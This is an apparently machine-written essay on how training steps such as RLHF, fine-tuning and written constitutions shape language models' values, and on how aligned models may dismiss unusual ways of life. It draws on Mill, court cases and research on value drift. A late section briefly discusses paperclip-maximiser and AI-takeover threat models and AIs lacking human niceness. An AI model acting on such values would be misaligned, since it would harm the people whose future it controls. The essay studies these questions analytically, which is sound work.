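# Keeping aligned AI from dismissing people whose ways of life it finds strange

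## How language models come by their values

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and Claude, made by Anthropic, run on such models. Their answers favour some courses of action over others, so anyone who asks them for advice gets values along with facts. Alignment means making an AI system act on the intentions or values of some person or group. Much of the worry about alignment concerns systems that do what nobody wanted. But even a successfully aligned model, one that acts just as its makers or most people would wish, can treat a harmless but unusual way of life as a mistake. A way of life here means a lasting pattern of practices and commitments that organises a person's life, such as a religious order, a subculture or an unusual household.

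More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and over 100 million pay for it, according to OpenAI figures reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief of December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. The weekly figure was 900 million in February. Many of these people want personal advice, and companies also use models to handle matters that affect other people. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list content moderation, healthcare, education, finance and law among the current uses. A model that moderates a forum has to judge whether a sermon on obedience is abuse or piety, and one that ranks job applicants has to judge whether six years in a monastery are a gap or a qualification. The preacher and the applicant may never use the model themselves. An agent, meaning a model that takes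 actions such as sending mail or making bookings, may choose which options its owner sees.

An adult in a strict religious community might ask a chatbot whether to turn down a university place, marry young and stay. In answer A, the chatbot urges them to go to university, explains what a degree does for earnings, warns about early marriage and offers help with telling the family. In answer B, it treats staying as a serious option, without recommending it, and helps them think through what they would miss on either path, whether the university would hold the place for a year, whether anyone is pressing them, and how hard it would be to leave later. Both answers can be polite and factually correct. Which one a model gives depends on several steps of training and on who controlled each step.

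### Text prediction

Training begins with a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model is given a passage and estimates the probability of each possible next word. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually followed more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue a preacher's letter or a careers brochure in the appropriate style. It has no settled view on the university question, but it has learned how people of many kinds write about such questions, and those who write more influence it more.

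People who write on the web have the most influence at this step, though as Ziems and colleagues point out, many of them never agreed to this use of their words or even heard of it. Developers also have influence, because the filters they design to separate good text from bad reflect their own values. A community that discourages internet use will supply little of the text about itself, and journalists, novelists and former members will probably supply more.

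### Worked examples

All training after text prediction is called post-training. It shapes how the model answers and what it approves of, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, prepare pairs of requests and good replies, and training makes the good replies more probable. A model trained on hundreds of career questions answered in the style of answer A will tend to pick up that style, even if nobody collecting the examples was thinking of religious communities.

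This stage seems to set more of a model's values than its modest purpose suggests. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models at intervals during post-training. They asked the copies 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had a separate model label each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. Training one Llama base model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was near its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of routine tasks, raised the probability of a neutral reply by only 0.01 and that of a reply supporting immigration by 0.15.

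Alpaca's compilers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but models trained on their dataset also learned a view on immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model that wrote its replies and tended to be polite and noncommittal. A developer who trains on WildChat therefore adopts choices that OpenAI's staff made for a different product.

### Human feedback

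In many pipelines, the next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, typically paid, see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply to a request, with higher scores for the sort of reply that raters picked. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for diverging too far from its starting version.

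Suppose most raters prefer answer A, which urges someone to go to university, to answer B, which helps them deliberate. The reward model will learn to score answers like A higher, and the language model will shift the same way on similar questions that no rater saw. The score doesn't show which raters preferred which answer, so how much influence the raters who chose B have depends on how the preferences are combined mathematically. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, so the result still depends on who the raters were.

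Raters have less say than this suggests. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses this passage as its main example of raters acting as an extension of the designers. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. When they hired raters, they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. If the researchers leaned towards answers like A, an applicant who kept choosing answers like B would have been at a disadvantage.

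Raters' answers may also not reflect preferences they actually hold. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. A rater who has never met anyone from a strict religious community may well have no view on A and B until asked for one, and is then likely to follow the conventions of their own surroundings.

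Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training usually left the values from supervised fine-tuning in place, because the chosen and rejected replies in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values. On climate change, however, one of their three methods raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.27. When they built pairs that differed sharply in values, as A and B do, preference training could reshape the model's values, and the result depended on the method.

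Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly varied the mixture of opinions in the training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups, divided by party, education or religion, gave different majority answers. From these they built eleven training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. When one group supplied most of the examples, the model sided with that group on an even larger share of the questions that the training covered. It also favored that group, though less strongly, on questions outside the training set. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched the proportions in the examples. How much the models exaggerated the majority view depended more on the choice and order of training methods than on the choice of base model.

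A lean of this kind can be hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples brought the models back to the middle, but DPO on the same examples left them close to where they had been. When a leaning model was the teacher for a smaller one, the smaller model picked up the lean even from material with no explicit opinion questions. A developer's model can therefore have a preference that appears nowhere in the developer's own data.

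Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and models of seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. The groups they studied were also large. A community that is a fraction of one percent of a country's population would not normally make up 10 percent of a training set, and might well be absent from it.

### A written constitution

Some developers also use a constitution, a written statement of principles for training a model or guiding its behaviour. Anthropic published a new one in January 2026. To produce training material, it has Claude use the text to generate conversations in which the principles matter, replies that fit them, and rankings of possible replies. The rankings can serve the same purpose as raters' choices in RLHF.

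The model has to judge whether answer A or B better fits, say, Anthropic's wish that Claude treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". That phrase seems to favour B. But Anthropic also wants Claude to speak frankly and out of care, and a model that had already learned to regard early marriage as a harm could rank A first as the frank and caring answer. Values learned in earlier training therefore still affect how the model reads a constitution.

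A developer's staff make most of the decisions about the values its models are meant to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, several Claude models and "many other contributors" as authors, and acknowledges external reviewers. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), anyone at the company may propose changes, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a cross-company group approves the result. The company also considers public feedback. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

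### Instructions at the point of use

After training, operators can also influence how a model responds. An operator is a business or other body that builds a product on someone else's model, usually giving it standing instructions that users do not see. The same model could answer a question one way on a church's counselling line and another way at a university's admissions desk.

OpenAI ranks these sources of instruction. The company sets boundaries, operators (which OpenAI calls developers) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that most of the rules in the October 2026 revision are defaults that operators and users can change. A user can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular perspective. Under the revision, the model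 should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks the user wants to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is a reasonable guard against flattery, but it also means that a believer who asks the university question without requesting a religious perspective should get the default approach, which comes from the earlier steps.

The defaults lean against moralising. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A model that writes the plan complies with the Spec, and one that opens with ethical questions about the trade violates it. But the tobacco entrepreneur has already decided what to do, whereas the person with the university place is asking for advice, and a rule against lecturing does not determine how much weight the model should give to staying. The October revision added a default on following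 relevant social norms, but this does not determine it either, because the norms of the community and those of the surrounding country may conflict. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Aligned to whom

An AI system can only be aligned relative to someone or something. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. The argument borrows from economics, where a principal is someone who gives a task to an agent. Problems can arise because the agent's stated objective doesn't capture what the principal wants, because the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or because several principals want different things. A system that avoids the first two problems can still serve one group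 to the detriment of another.

LaCroix's point about several principals holds for language models. LaCroix treats a machine's values as an objective that people program into it, which the Alpaca result shows is too simple for these models, but the point doesn't depend on that. Suppose answer A is what most raters chose, what the developer's staff would tell their own children and what most people in a national survey would endorse. A model that gives answer A is then aligned to the raters, the staff and the public. It may be poorly aligned to the person who asked, if that person wanted help weighing a decision, and to the community, which the answer affects but which nobody consulted. Answer B would disappoint other people. A former member of the community who wishes someone had urged them to leave might call it timid.

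A model's reference group is the people whose judgments serve as the standard for training or measuring its values. The same weights can count as aligned under one reference group and misaligned under another. Developers of more capable models still have to choose a reference group, and OpenAI concedes as much about ethics: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

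## What counts as dismissing a way of life

Dismissing a way of life means giving a person's interests, reasons or choices less weight because the way of life behind them is unfamiliar or disliked. Urging a believer to take up a university place, as answer A does, may be good or bad advice, but it is dismissal only if the believer's reasons for staying count for less because of the life they come from. A chatbot can take seriously the wish to stay near family and marry within the faith, compare it with what a degree would bring, and still recommend university without dismissing anyone. It does dismiss the believer if it treats that wish as a sign of indoctrination in a member of a strict church but would accept the same wish from someone taking over the family farm.

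### Six forms

The plainest form of dismissal is ranking a way of life as worth less than others. A model helping an agency choose foster homes might score three adults who share the parenting below a married couple with the same income, experience and references.

Another form of dismissal is treating difference as illness. A chatbot does this when it suggests grief counselling to someone who mentions that they speak to their dead grandmother every morning at the family shrine, as their parents did before them.

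Leaving out a perspective is harder to notice, because each answer can look fine by itself. For example, a Muslim user might ask how to pay for a house and get a clear account of mortgages that doesn't mention the interest-free arrangements many observant Muslims look for. Regularly leaving out a relevant perspective is called omissive bias.

Caricature represents a group by exaggerated or stereotyped differences that its members do not show. For example, a model asked for a story about an Amish teenager might write about a boy who has never seen a telephone and dreams only of escape. Researchers have measured both omission and stereotyping in language models.

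People can also dismiss a way of life by overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024) recounts how doctors in Madrid in 2018 gave blood to a Jehovah's Witness under anaesthetic who had refused it in writing. The Court accepted that the staff acted out of concern to treat their patient, in a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *European Court Says Spain Violated Rights of Jehovah's Witness in Authorizing Blood* (2024).

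Finally, a model may refuse to engage. For example, when three partners who live together ask for help drafting their wills, a chatbot may tell them to see a lawyer, even though it writes a draft for a married couple with an equally complicated estate.

### Ignorance, disagreement and harm

If a model doesn't know how an interest-free house purchase works, the user can explain it. If the explanation changes the answer, ignorance was probably the only problem. If the model politely acknowledges the explanation and goes back to suggesting mortgages, something else is wrong. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since the user gets a useless answer in both cases.

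Open disagreement differs from dismissal because someone who says "I think you would regret this, and here is why" has to deal with the other person's reasons. That can be more respectful than bland approval, which often ignores those reasons. Criticism based on harm also identifies someone the practice hurts. But people often present dislike as concern, so the word "harm" in a reply establishes little until the critic says who is being harmed and how.

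### Mill's defence of unusual lives

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for leaving unusual lives alone in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well-Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people are fallible and that most of what they believe is only half true, so their agreement is worth little unless they have freely compared opposing views. He applied the same reasoning to conduct, saying that there should be "different experiments of living", with free scope for varieties of character "short of injury to others", because people find out what a way of life is worth when somebody tries it.

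On Mill's first argument, an unusual life is valuable partly as evidence for everyone else, which is an odd way to defend a monastery whose way of life is fifteen centuries old. His second argument is that choosing one's own course is part of living well. This suits an eccentric better than a nun, who may value obedience above choosing, though she can choose obedience. Mill's case is therefore weaker for traditional communities than for individual nonconformists.

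In *On Liberty*, Mill argues for the harm principle, that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is a reason to argue, plead or warn, but never enough to justify force. Answer A is permissible by this standard, since a chatbot giving advice forces nobody. A model that deletes a sermon or rejects a job application is closer to using force. But Mill also feared the pressure of prevailing opinion, which can shape lives without any law, and a widely used chatbot could exert a lot of that pressure.

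Mill exempted children from the principle, and also whole societies he considered backward, for which he thought despotism could be legitimate. The second exemption is a fair example of what his argument was supposed to prevent. He was more careful about Mormon polygamy. He thought it chained half the community, yet he opposed suppressing it by force provided that dissatisfied members were free to leave, a condition liberals have argued about ever since.

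### Groups that restrict their own members

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that women often had far less freedom to leave than men. She took examples from marriage law. In Israel, Orthodox religious law governed divorce between Jews, and a wife whose husband withheld a bill of divorce could not remarry. In India, a Muslim husband could end a marriage at any time, while his wife needed serious cause and a religious judge's permission. Okin borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's point that the terms on which people can leave affect how much say they have while they stay. A wife who would be destitute after a divorce, for example, has less say in her marriage.

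Okin concluded that anyone claiming rights for a group must consult its women, not only its elders or men, and that groups seeking official recognition should first make their marriage laws equal. In an earlier essay, she went further and suggested that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed.

Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agreed with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict, but sided with toleration. Under the toleration Kukathas defends, the state may not force a group to become more liberal, but the group gets no subsidy, no exemption from the law and no right to survive. Its leaders' authority depends on members' acquiescence. Members may always leave, and a court can annul a forced marriage.

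Okin had objected that a person's acquiescence means little if her community has taught her from birth to feel inferior, and that families can coerce daughters in private, where no court will see it. Kukathas concedes both points but questions the remedies. He argues that elites who can dominate a small group are also well placed to capture a larger power set up to correct them, and that treating a woman's acceptance of her community as inauthentic takes away what voice she has. His example is the Australian policy of removing Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and raising them in white foster homes. The officials, mostly well-intentioned, thought they were giving the children an education and a better start, but the policy traumatised the children and their parents.

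That example is a strong reason to distrust forcible rescue, but a weaker reason to avoid criticism. Kukathas says that acquiescence does not put a practice beyond serious criticism. One can therefore tolerate a community while thinking it badly mistaken, and a chatbot can help someone live in it without praising it.

Freedom to leave can also be a formality. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, describes the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some left and the leader sent others away, since polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Many of them struggled with drugs, unemployment and isolation. Ben-Porath proposes "entrance paths" that help adults who have left find work, company and a part in civic life, which requires less interference with the group itself. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group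 Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, adds that theorists framed the problem as a choice between exit and state intervention because they overlooked how the state itself helps make members vulnerable. For someone asking a chatbot about leaving, having somewhere to sleep next month may matter more than having a right to go.

### Four questions

A parochial judgment is a negative judgment that rests on the customs of the judge's own group and not on a harm or reason that outsiders to that group could recognise. Four questions help to identify one:

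1. Does the critic name an identifiable harm?
2. Would the critic object to the same feature in a familiar life?
3. Would informed members recognise the description?
4. Can members, above all children, refuse or leave?

Naming a harm means saying who suffers, what they suffer and roughly how likely it is. Unlike "she will earn less", "it's a waste of a life" doesn't do this. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied much the same standard to the Amish, a Christian community that rejects cars and television. The Court wrote that a way of life that is "odd or even erratic" but interferes with nobody's rights or interests is "not to be condemned because it is different".

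The drawback of the requirement is that it admits only harms that outsiders can recognise, which excludes the danger the Amish parents cared about most, the loss of their children's salvation. But it also stops a religious majority from condemning people on the same kind of ground, and I see no version of it that would admit the parents' concern and exclude the majority's.

The comparison with a familiar life is meant to expose double standards. People who object to obedience in a convent might ask whether they also object to it in the army. People who object to a sect that fills its children's evenings might ask whether they object to competitive gymnastics for the same reason. A double standard does not prove that the unusual practice is harmless, because the familiar one may deserve criticism too. *Yoder* also contains a double standard. The majority said that the Amish would have had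 no claim if they had rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as the writer Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond. That may be sound law, since the American constitution gives religion special protection, but it is an arbitrary way to decide which lives deserve a hearing.

Informed members can catch errors that outsiders miss. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore the headscarf, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Critics who saw only subordination missed those reasons. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, accused Okin of "monolithic" portraits of migrant cultures, drawn from criminal trials in which defendants had pleaded their culture as an excuse. The best correction is Okin's own advice to ask the women, and to ask the young as well. People can also recognise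 a description as accurate without liking the life it describes, so a former member may accept every word of a community's account of itself and be glad to have left.

How easily members can leave affects how much their acceptance proves. If an adult with savings and friends outside stays in a demanding community, that is some evidence that the life suits them, but a child's staying is almost none. Difficulty in leaving makes any real harm more serious, but it is not enough to condemn a group, because families and careers are also hard to leave.

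The answers do not add up to a score. A judgment is plainly parochial if it is based on no specific harm, applies only to strangers, and relies on a description of their way of life that they would not recognise, but most real cases are more mixed.

### Hard cases

By staying, the adult with the university place stands to lose chiefly earnings and chances to change course later. These losses fall mainly on the person choosing. Most advisers would mention such losses to someone leaving school to join a touring band and then help with the plan, and they should do the same here. Answer B's questions about pressure and the difficulty of leaving are fair because the replies would change the advice. Answer A's facts about earnings and early marriage are also fair, but the answer is at fault because it never presents staying as something a sensible person could choose. For a fifteen-year-old, the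 balance would shift towards keeping the place open, and marriage at that age would itself be a harm.

#### Refusing blood

The patient in the Madrid case was Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness from Soria, Spain. In August 2017 she signed an advance directive refusing transfusions, even to save her life. In June 2018, bleeding heavily, she refused again on the Soria hospital's consent form. The hospital sent her by ambulance to a Madrid hospital known for treatment without transfusion. While she was on the way, doctors in Madrid faxed a duty judge to say that a patient was coming who had verbally rejected "all types of treatment". In fact she had refused only blood. The judge found no reliable evidence of a refusal and authorised whatever was necessary to save her life. She arrived fully alert, but nobody told her about the decision or asked for her consent to the operation. Surgeons gave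 her three transfusions, which she later described as "like a rape of my person".

Death is a clearly identifiable harm, but here it would have fallen on a competent adult who had written down what she wanted, and hospitals let such adults refuse chemotherapy. Mill would have let the doctors argue with her until she was anaesthetised, but not overrule her. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of her right to private life, read in the light of freedom of religion. Its grounds were narrower than Mill's. According to its own summary, *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), the decision to treat her had left out essential information about her recorded wishes. Doctors may treat a patient in an emergency if they have made every reasonable effort to establish her wishes and still have real grounds for doubt.

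Members' accounts need checking as well. *Grand Chamber of the European Court Upholds Patient Autonomy for Jehovah's Witnesses*, on the denomination's website, gives the impression that the patient handed her directive to the Madrid doctors. The Court recorded that she produced no document there.

If the patient is a child of four, the harm is the same, but the parents choose it for a child who cannot refuse or join another church. Courts in Britain and the United States regularly authorise transfusions in such cases, and a chatbot would be badly wrong to tell the parents that the decision was a private matter of faith. It could still speak to them as people trying to protect their child from something they believe to be terrible. The test is inconclusive for a patient of sixteen, who may hold the belief as firmly as the parents do, and age is a poor measure of whether someone could have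 come to think otherwise.

#### Amish schooling

Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen. In *Yoder*, three Amish fathers had kept children of fourteen and fifteen at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father five dollars. The state argued that children who later left the community would be ill-equipped for life. The Supreme Court called this speculative and ruled for the parents. The Amish gave their teenagers practical training, and the record showed no unemployment or crime among the local Amish. One or two more years of school seemed unlikely to help them much. The comparison with familiar lives also favoured the parents, because until 1933 Wisconsin had accepted an eighth-grade education as enough for anyone.

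Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, wanted the court to consider the children's own views. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she shared her father's objection to high school. Douglas wanted a hearing for the other two, who might have hoped to become pianists or astronauts. He also cited evidence that some Amish leave, including a defection rate of 30 percent in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 percent elsewhere. A flattering picture of a group can also be a caricature. Douglas thought the majority had idealized the Amish, and he cited research on their drinking and suicide rates to show that they were much like other people.

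I think Douglas had the stronger argument here, though hearing the children would not have settled it. A fourteen-year-old, Amish or suburban, can sincerely prefer the only life they have known. The test shows that calling Amish schooling "ignorance" is parochial, but not how many years of school a child is owed.

#### Deaf parents who hope for a deaf child

Many people who call themselves Deaf, with a capital D, see themselves as a community with its own languages and don't consider deafness a defect. Some hope for a deaf child, just as most parents hope their child will share their language. Hearing people often find this shocking, but the hope harms nobody. A chatbot that responded by suggesting counselling would be treating a difference as an illness.

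Acting on the hope is harder to assess. If the parents choose an embryo likely to be deaf, the resulting child would not otherwise have existed, so it is difficult to say whom they have made worse off, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. If they decline a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, the child already exists, and implants generally do more for spoken language when surgeons fit them early. By the time the child is old enough to decide, an implant will usually help less. Hearing specialists and Deaf adults are both informed, but they disagree about how large that loss is. Here the questions about harm and about members' own descriptions lead to different conclusions, and I do not know of a neutral way to choose between them.

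#### A group that encourages self-starvation

An online group whose members urge one another to starve is an easier case, at least when judging the practice. Starvation can cause grave harm or death, and some of those at risk are minors. Members may insist that outsiders misdescribe them, but an eating disorder can distort a person's judgment about food and their own body, so whether they accept a description is weaker evidence of its accuracy than usual. Some sports, though more familiar, also involve dangerous weight-cutting, which is a reason to criticise those sports too.

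A model should not help the group recruit or give its members techniques, but it can refuse to do so and still dismiss a member. For example, a member might write that the group is the only place where nobody is disgusted by them. That is a reason for staying, and a reply with only a warning and a helpline number does not address it. The model is right to treat the condition as an illness, but it should also respond to that reason.

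### Too much deference

A model can also be too deferential, accepting a harm because someone has presented it as custom or because someone in authority wants it. If a fifteen-year-old girl writes that her parents have arranged her marriage and she is frightened, a model that replies by talking about respect for family traditions leaves her without help.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested a related tendency in eleven models. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each article had a mild and a severe restriction, and each restriction was set in normal times, civil unrest and natural disaster. Machine translation brought the total to 1,152 scenarios across eight languages. GPT-4.1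 graded the models' written replies from 1 (strong rejection of the government's action) to 5 (strong endorsement).

Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. For GPT-3.5, the oldest model, average endorsement was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. Natural disasters raised endorsement more than civil unrest did.

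A standing instruction could move the scores even further. When it described the model as a staunch defender of government authority, the average for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 2.27 to nearly 5, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. An operator could presumably produce similar deference to a church or a family, although Samway and colleagues did not test that.

A high score is not always an error, because closing a road after an earthquake limits freedom of movement and may be right. Better evidence that models endorse restrictions too readily comes from a small comparison with people. Four annotators rated 20 of the scenarios, and nine of the eleven models differed significantly from them in written replies, mostly by endorsing restrictions more. When the models answered with a number, none differed significantly. With so few annotators, this is only suggestive, and newer models have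 replaced most of those tested.

It was always the government that limited rights, and those affected were described only as "people". The scores therefore measure deference to the state. A model that resists a minister's order to close a school might still defer to a father who keeps his daughter out of school.

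## The argument that alignment could leave unusual people undervalued

Nobody has to intend dismissal for it to happen. A developer could set out to serve the public, succeed, and release a model that gives too little weight to a believer's reasons for staying in their community. The argument for this possibility has four premises:

1. Ways of life rest partly on differing values, and not only on factual mistakes.
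2. An aligned system takes its standard from particular people.
3. By that standard, some harmless lives score low even though the people living them endorse them.
4. The system acts on the standard in matters that affect those lives.

If all four premises are true, a system that works as intended will treat some people worse than others whose situation is otherwise the same. A model that marks down three adults who apply to foster a child together may accurately reflect what most of the public thinks of such households. Premises 2 and 3 are partly empirical, and researchers can test them by comparing models' answers with those of different groups. Each premise also faces objections of principle.

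### Values and mistakes

People who live differently may mostly disagree with everyone else about facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him, because he wanted the diamond. If every unusual way of life rested on a factual mistake like Fred's, a model would only need to give people accurate information. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood because she believes God forbids it is making such a mistake if God does not forbid it.

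Many unusual lives involve no belief of that kind. No discovery would show that a stamp collector or a fan of noise music had made an error. Religious lives do involve such beliefs, but the desires that go with them may outlast the beliefs. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He eventually learns that there are no such beings, but his wish to stop hating people grows stronger over the years. A nun who lost her faith might similarly go on wanting silence, poverty and the company of her sisters, or she might leave the convent.

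So the first premise holds up well for hobbies, households and much of religious life. It is weakest for practices that depend on a single doctrine, but even there a model probably couldn't settle the matter by giving the facts, since the two sides disagree about them.

### Whether a faithful copy would be tolerant

The second premise follows from the point that a system can only be aligned relative to someone. LaCroix separates a system's shareholders, such as its developer and users, from its stakeholders, the people it affects. In predictive policing, which uses records of past arrests, the communities most affected by the system have the least opportunity to correct it.

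But the people who set the standard may be tolerant. Most citizens of a liberal country who find convents strange don't want to close them, and a system that copied their values faithfully would copy that restraint along with the distaste. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this thought with an invented sect, the humans-who-like-paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and careful to obey the law, and they mainly want to spend their money making paperclips, which they keep in their garages and backyards. Carlsmith argues that by ordinary liberal norms, this is their own business. Someone who objects has a "meddling preference", a preference about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs.

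For Carlsmith, being nice to people with different values includes giving their preferences some weight in their own right, even if one thinks those preferences pointless. He does not go as far as preference utilitarianism, the theory that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, which he rejects partly because of the problem sadists pose for it. On this account, toleration is one of the things people value, so an AI with ordinary human values would leave the garages alone. An AI that cared only about the best use of resources would empty them and fill them with something better.

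This is a good objection to inferring bad treatment directly from a low score, because a standard can rank a life low and also forbid anyone to act on the ranking. It is less certain that a trained model would learn both parts. A rater who would never interfere with a neighbour can still prefer answer A, which urges the believer to go to university, because the task is only to pick the better advice. The reward model learns only from that choice, which doesn't show the rater's restraint. Thousands of such choices could teach a model what tolerant people disapprove of without teaching it that they mostly keep their disapproval to themselves.

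Toleration also protects people less than it seems to. The paperclip sect needs only to be left alone, but a former monk applying for a job needs someone to count his six years of monastic work as experience. An employer can reject him for those years while sincerely believing that monasteries should be free to exist. Similarly, a chatbot that never mentions interest-free ways to buy a house interferes with nobody, but it serves observant Muslims badly.

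Someone also has to decide what belongs to whom, and Carlsmith acknowledges that people dispute these boundaries, for example over how much of a child's life parents should control. A majority is likely to set them to suit the ways of life it already understands. Even Mill made an exception to his principle of liberty for societies he thought backward.

#### Artificial minds and human strangers

Carlsmith invented the sect as a human counterpart to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith separates the fear that such an AI will kill people and take their property from the fear that it will come to control the future and fill it with worthless things. The first would be aggression, which justifies forceful defence, but the second could happen peacefully. If the sect grew rich by honest work and eventually spent most of the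 universe's resources on paperclips, Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but not a justification for treating the sect as invaders.

Carlsmith also argues that if people come to share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally, different values alone should not exclude those AIs from influence over society. It is difficult to determine which AIs have such interests, but Mormons and noise musicians clearly do. The distinction between competing with a way of life and attacking it applies to them too. A person can hope that a sect stays small and argue against it in public, but still owe its members a fair hearing when they apply for a job.

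Intelligence does not guarantee respect for strange ways of life. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky regards niceness as "very contingent and specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures", and expects AIs to lack it by default. Even someone who would welcome a future full of alien minds, enjoying themselves in ways no human could understand, is expressing a human hope, and those minds might not feel the same way about humans.

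This claim about machines in general is much bleaker than the four premises require. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of both sympathy and contempt for outsiders. The more modest lesson is that developers who want a model to treat human minorities fairly have to train it to do so and check the result. Neither general ability nor politeness towards most users guarantees that fairness.

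### What people would want if they knew more

Another defense of alignment is that a system should follow the values people would hold if they knew more and thought more carefully. Someone who thinks convents waste women's lives may never have talked to a nun. If better information would remove that prejudice, a low score under premise 3 reflects the public's ignorance, and a good enough system would correct for it.

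Yudkowsky's proposal for doing this is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It is meant for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and is also an answer to the question of which humans AI should be aligned with. The AI would start with everyone now alive and work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished to be. It would also model how people would influence one another as they matured together. Then it would act where the resulting wishes agreed.

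Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, explains the motive for it with the example of the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. People today may be just as wrong about something, so builders should give the machine a method for improving on their values instead of a copy of those values.

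The programmers, whom Yudkowsky calls "ordinary shmucks", get no larger vote than anyone else. The Arbital account also includes young children and uncontacted tribes that have never heard of AI, because ignoring living people for being powerless would be especially unfair. Counting every living person equally is supposed to be a simple rule that rivals could accept before anyone knew the outcome. A critic commenting below the article doubted that this rule was so obvious. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a traditionalist might want to count everyone who has ever lived.

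#### How CEV would protect a minority

Several features of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) favour people with unusual lives. The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it leaves alone the many matters on which they would still differ. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from a paperclip maximiser, but they would not agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the maximiser and let people choose their own pizza. The AI should also respect people's commitments. For example, Arbital considers it unhelpful to give a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to them.

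Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would also require less agreement than making something specific happen. A small religious order that cared intensely about its own survival could therefore expect to defeat a large public that mildly disliked it.

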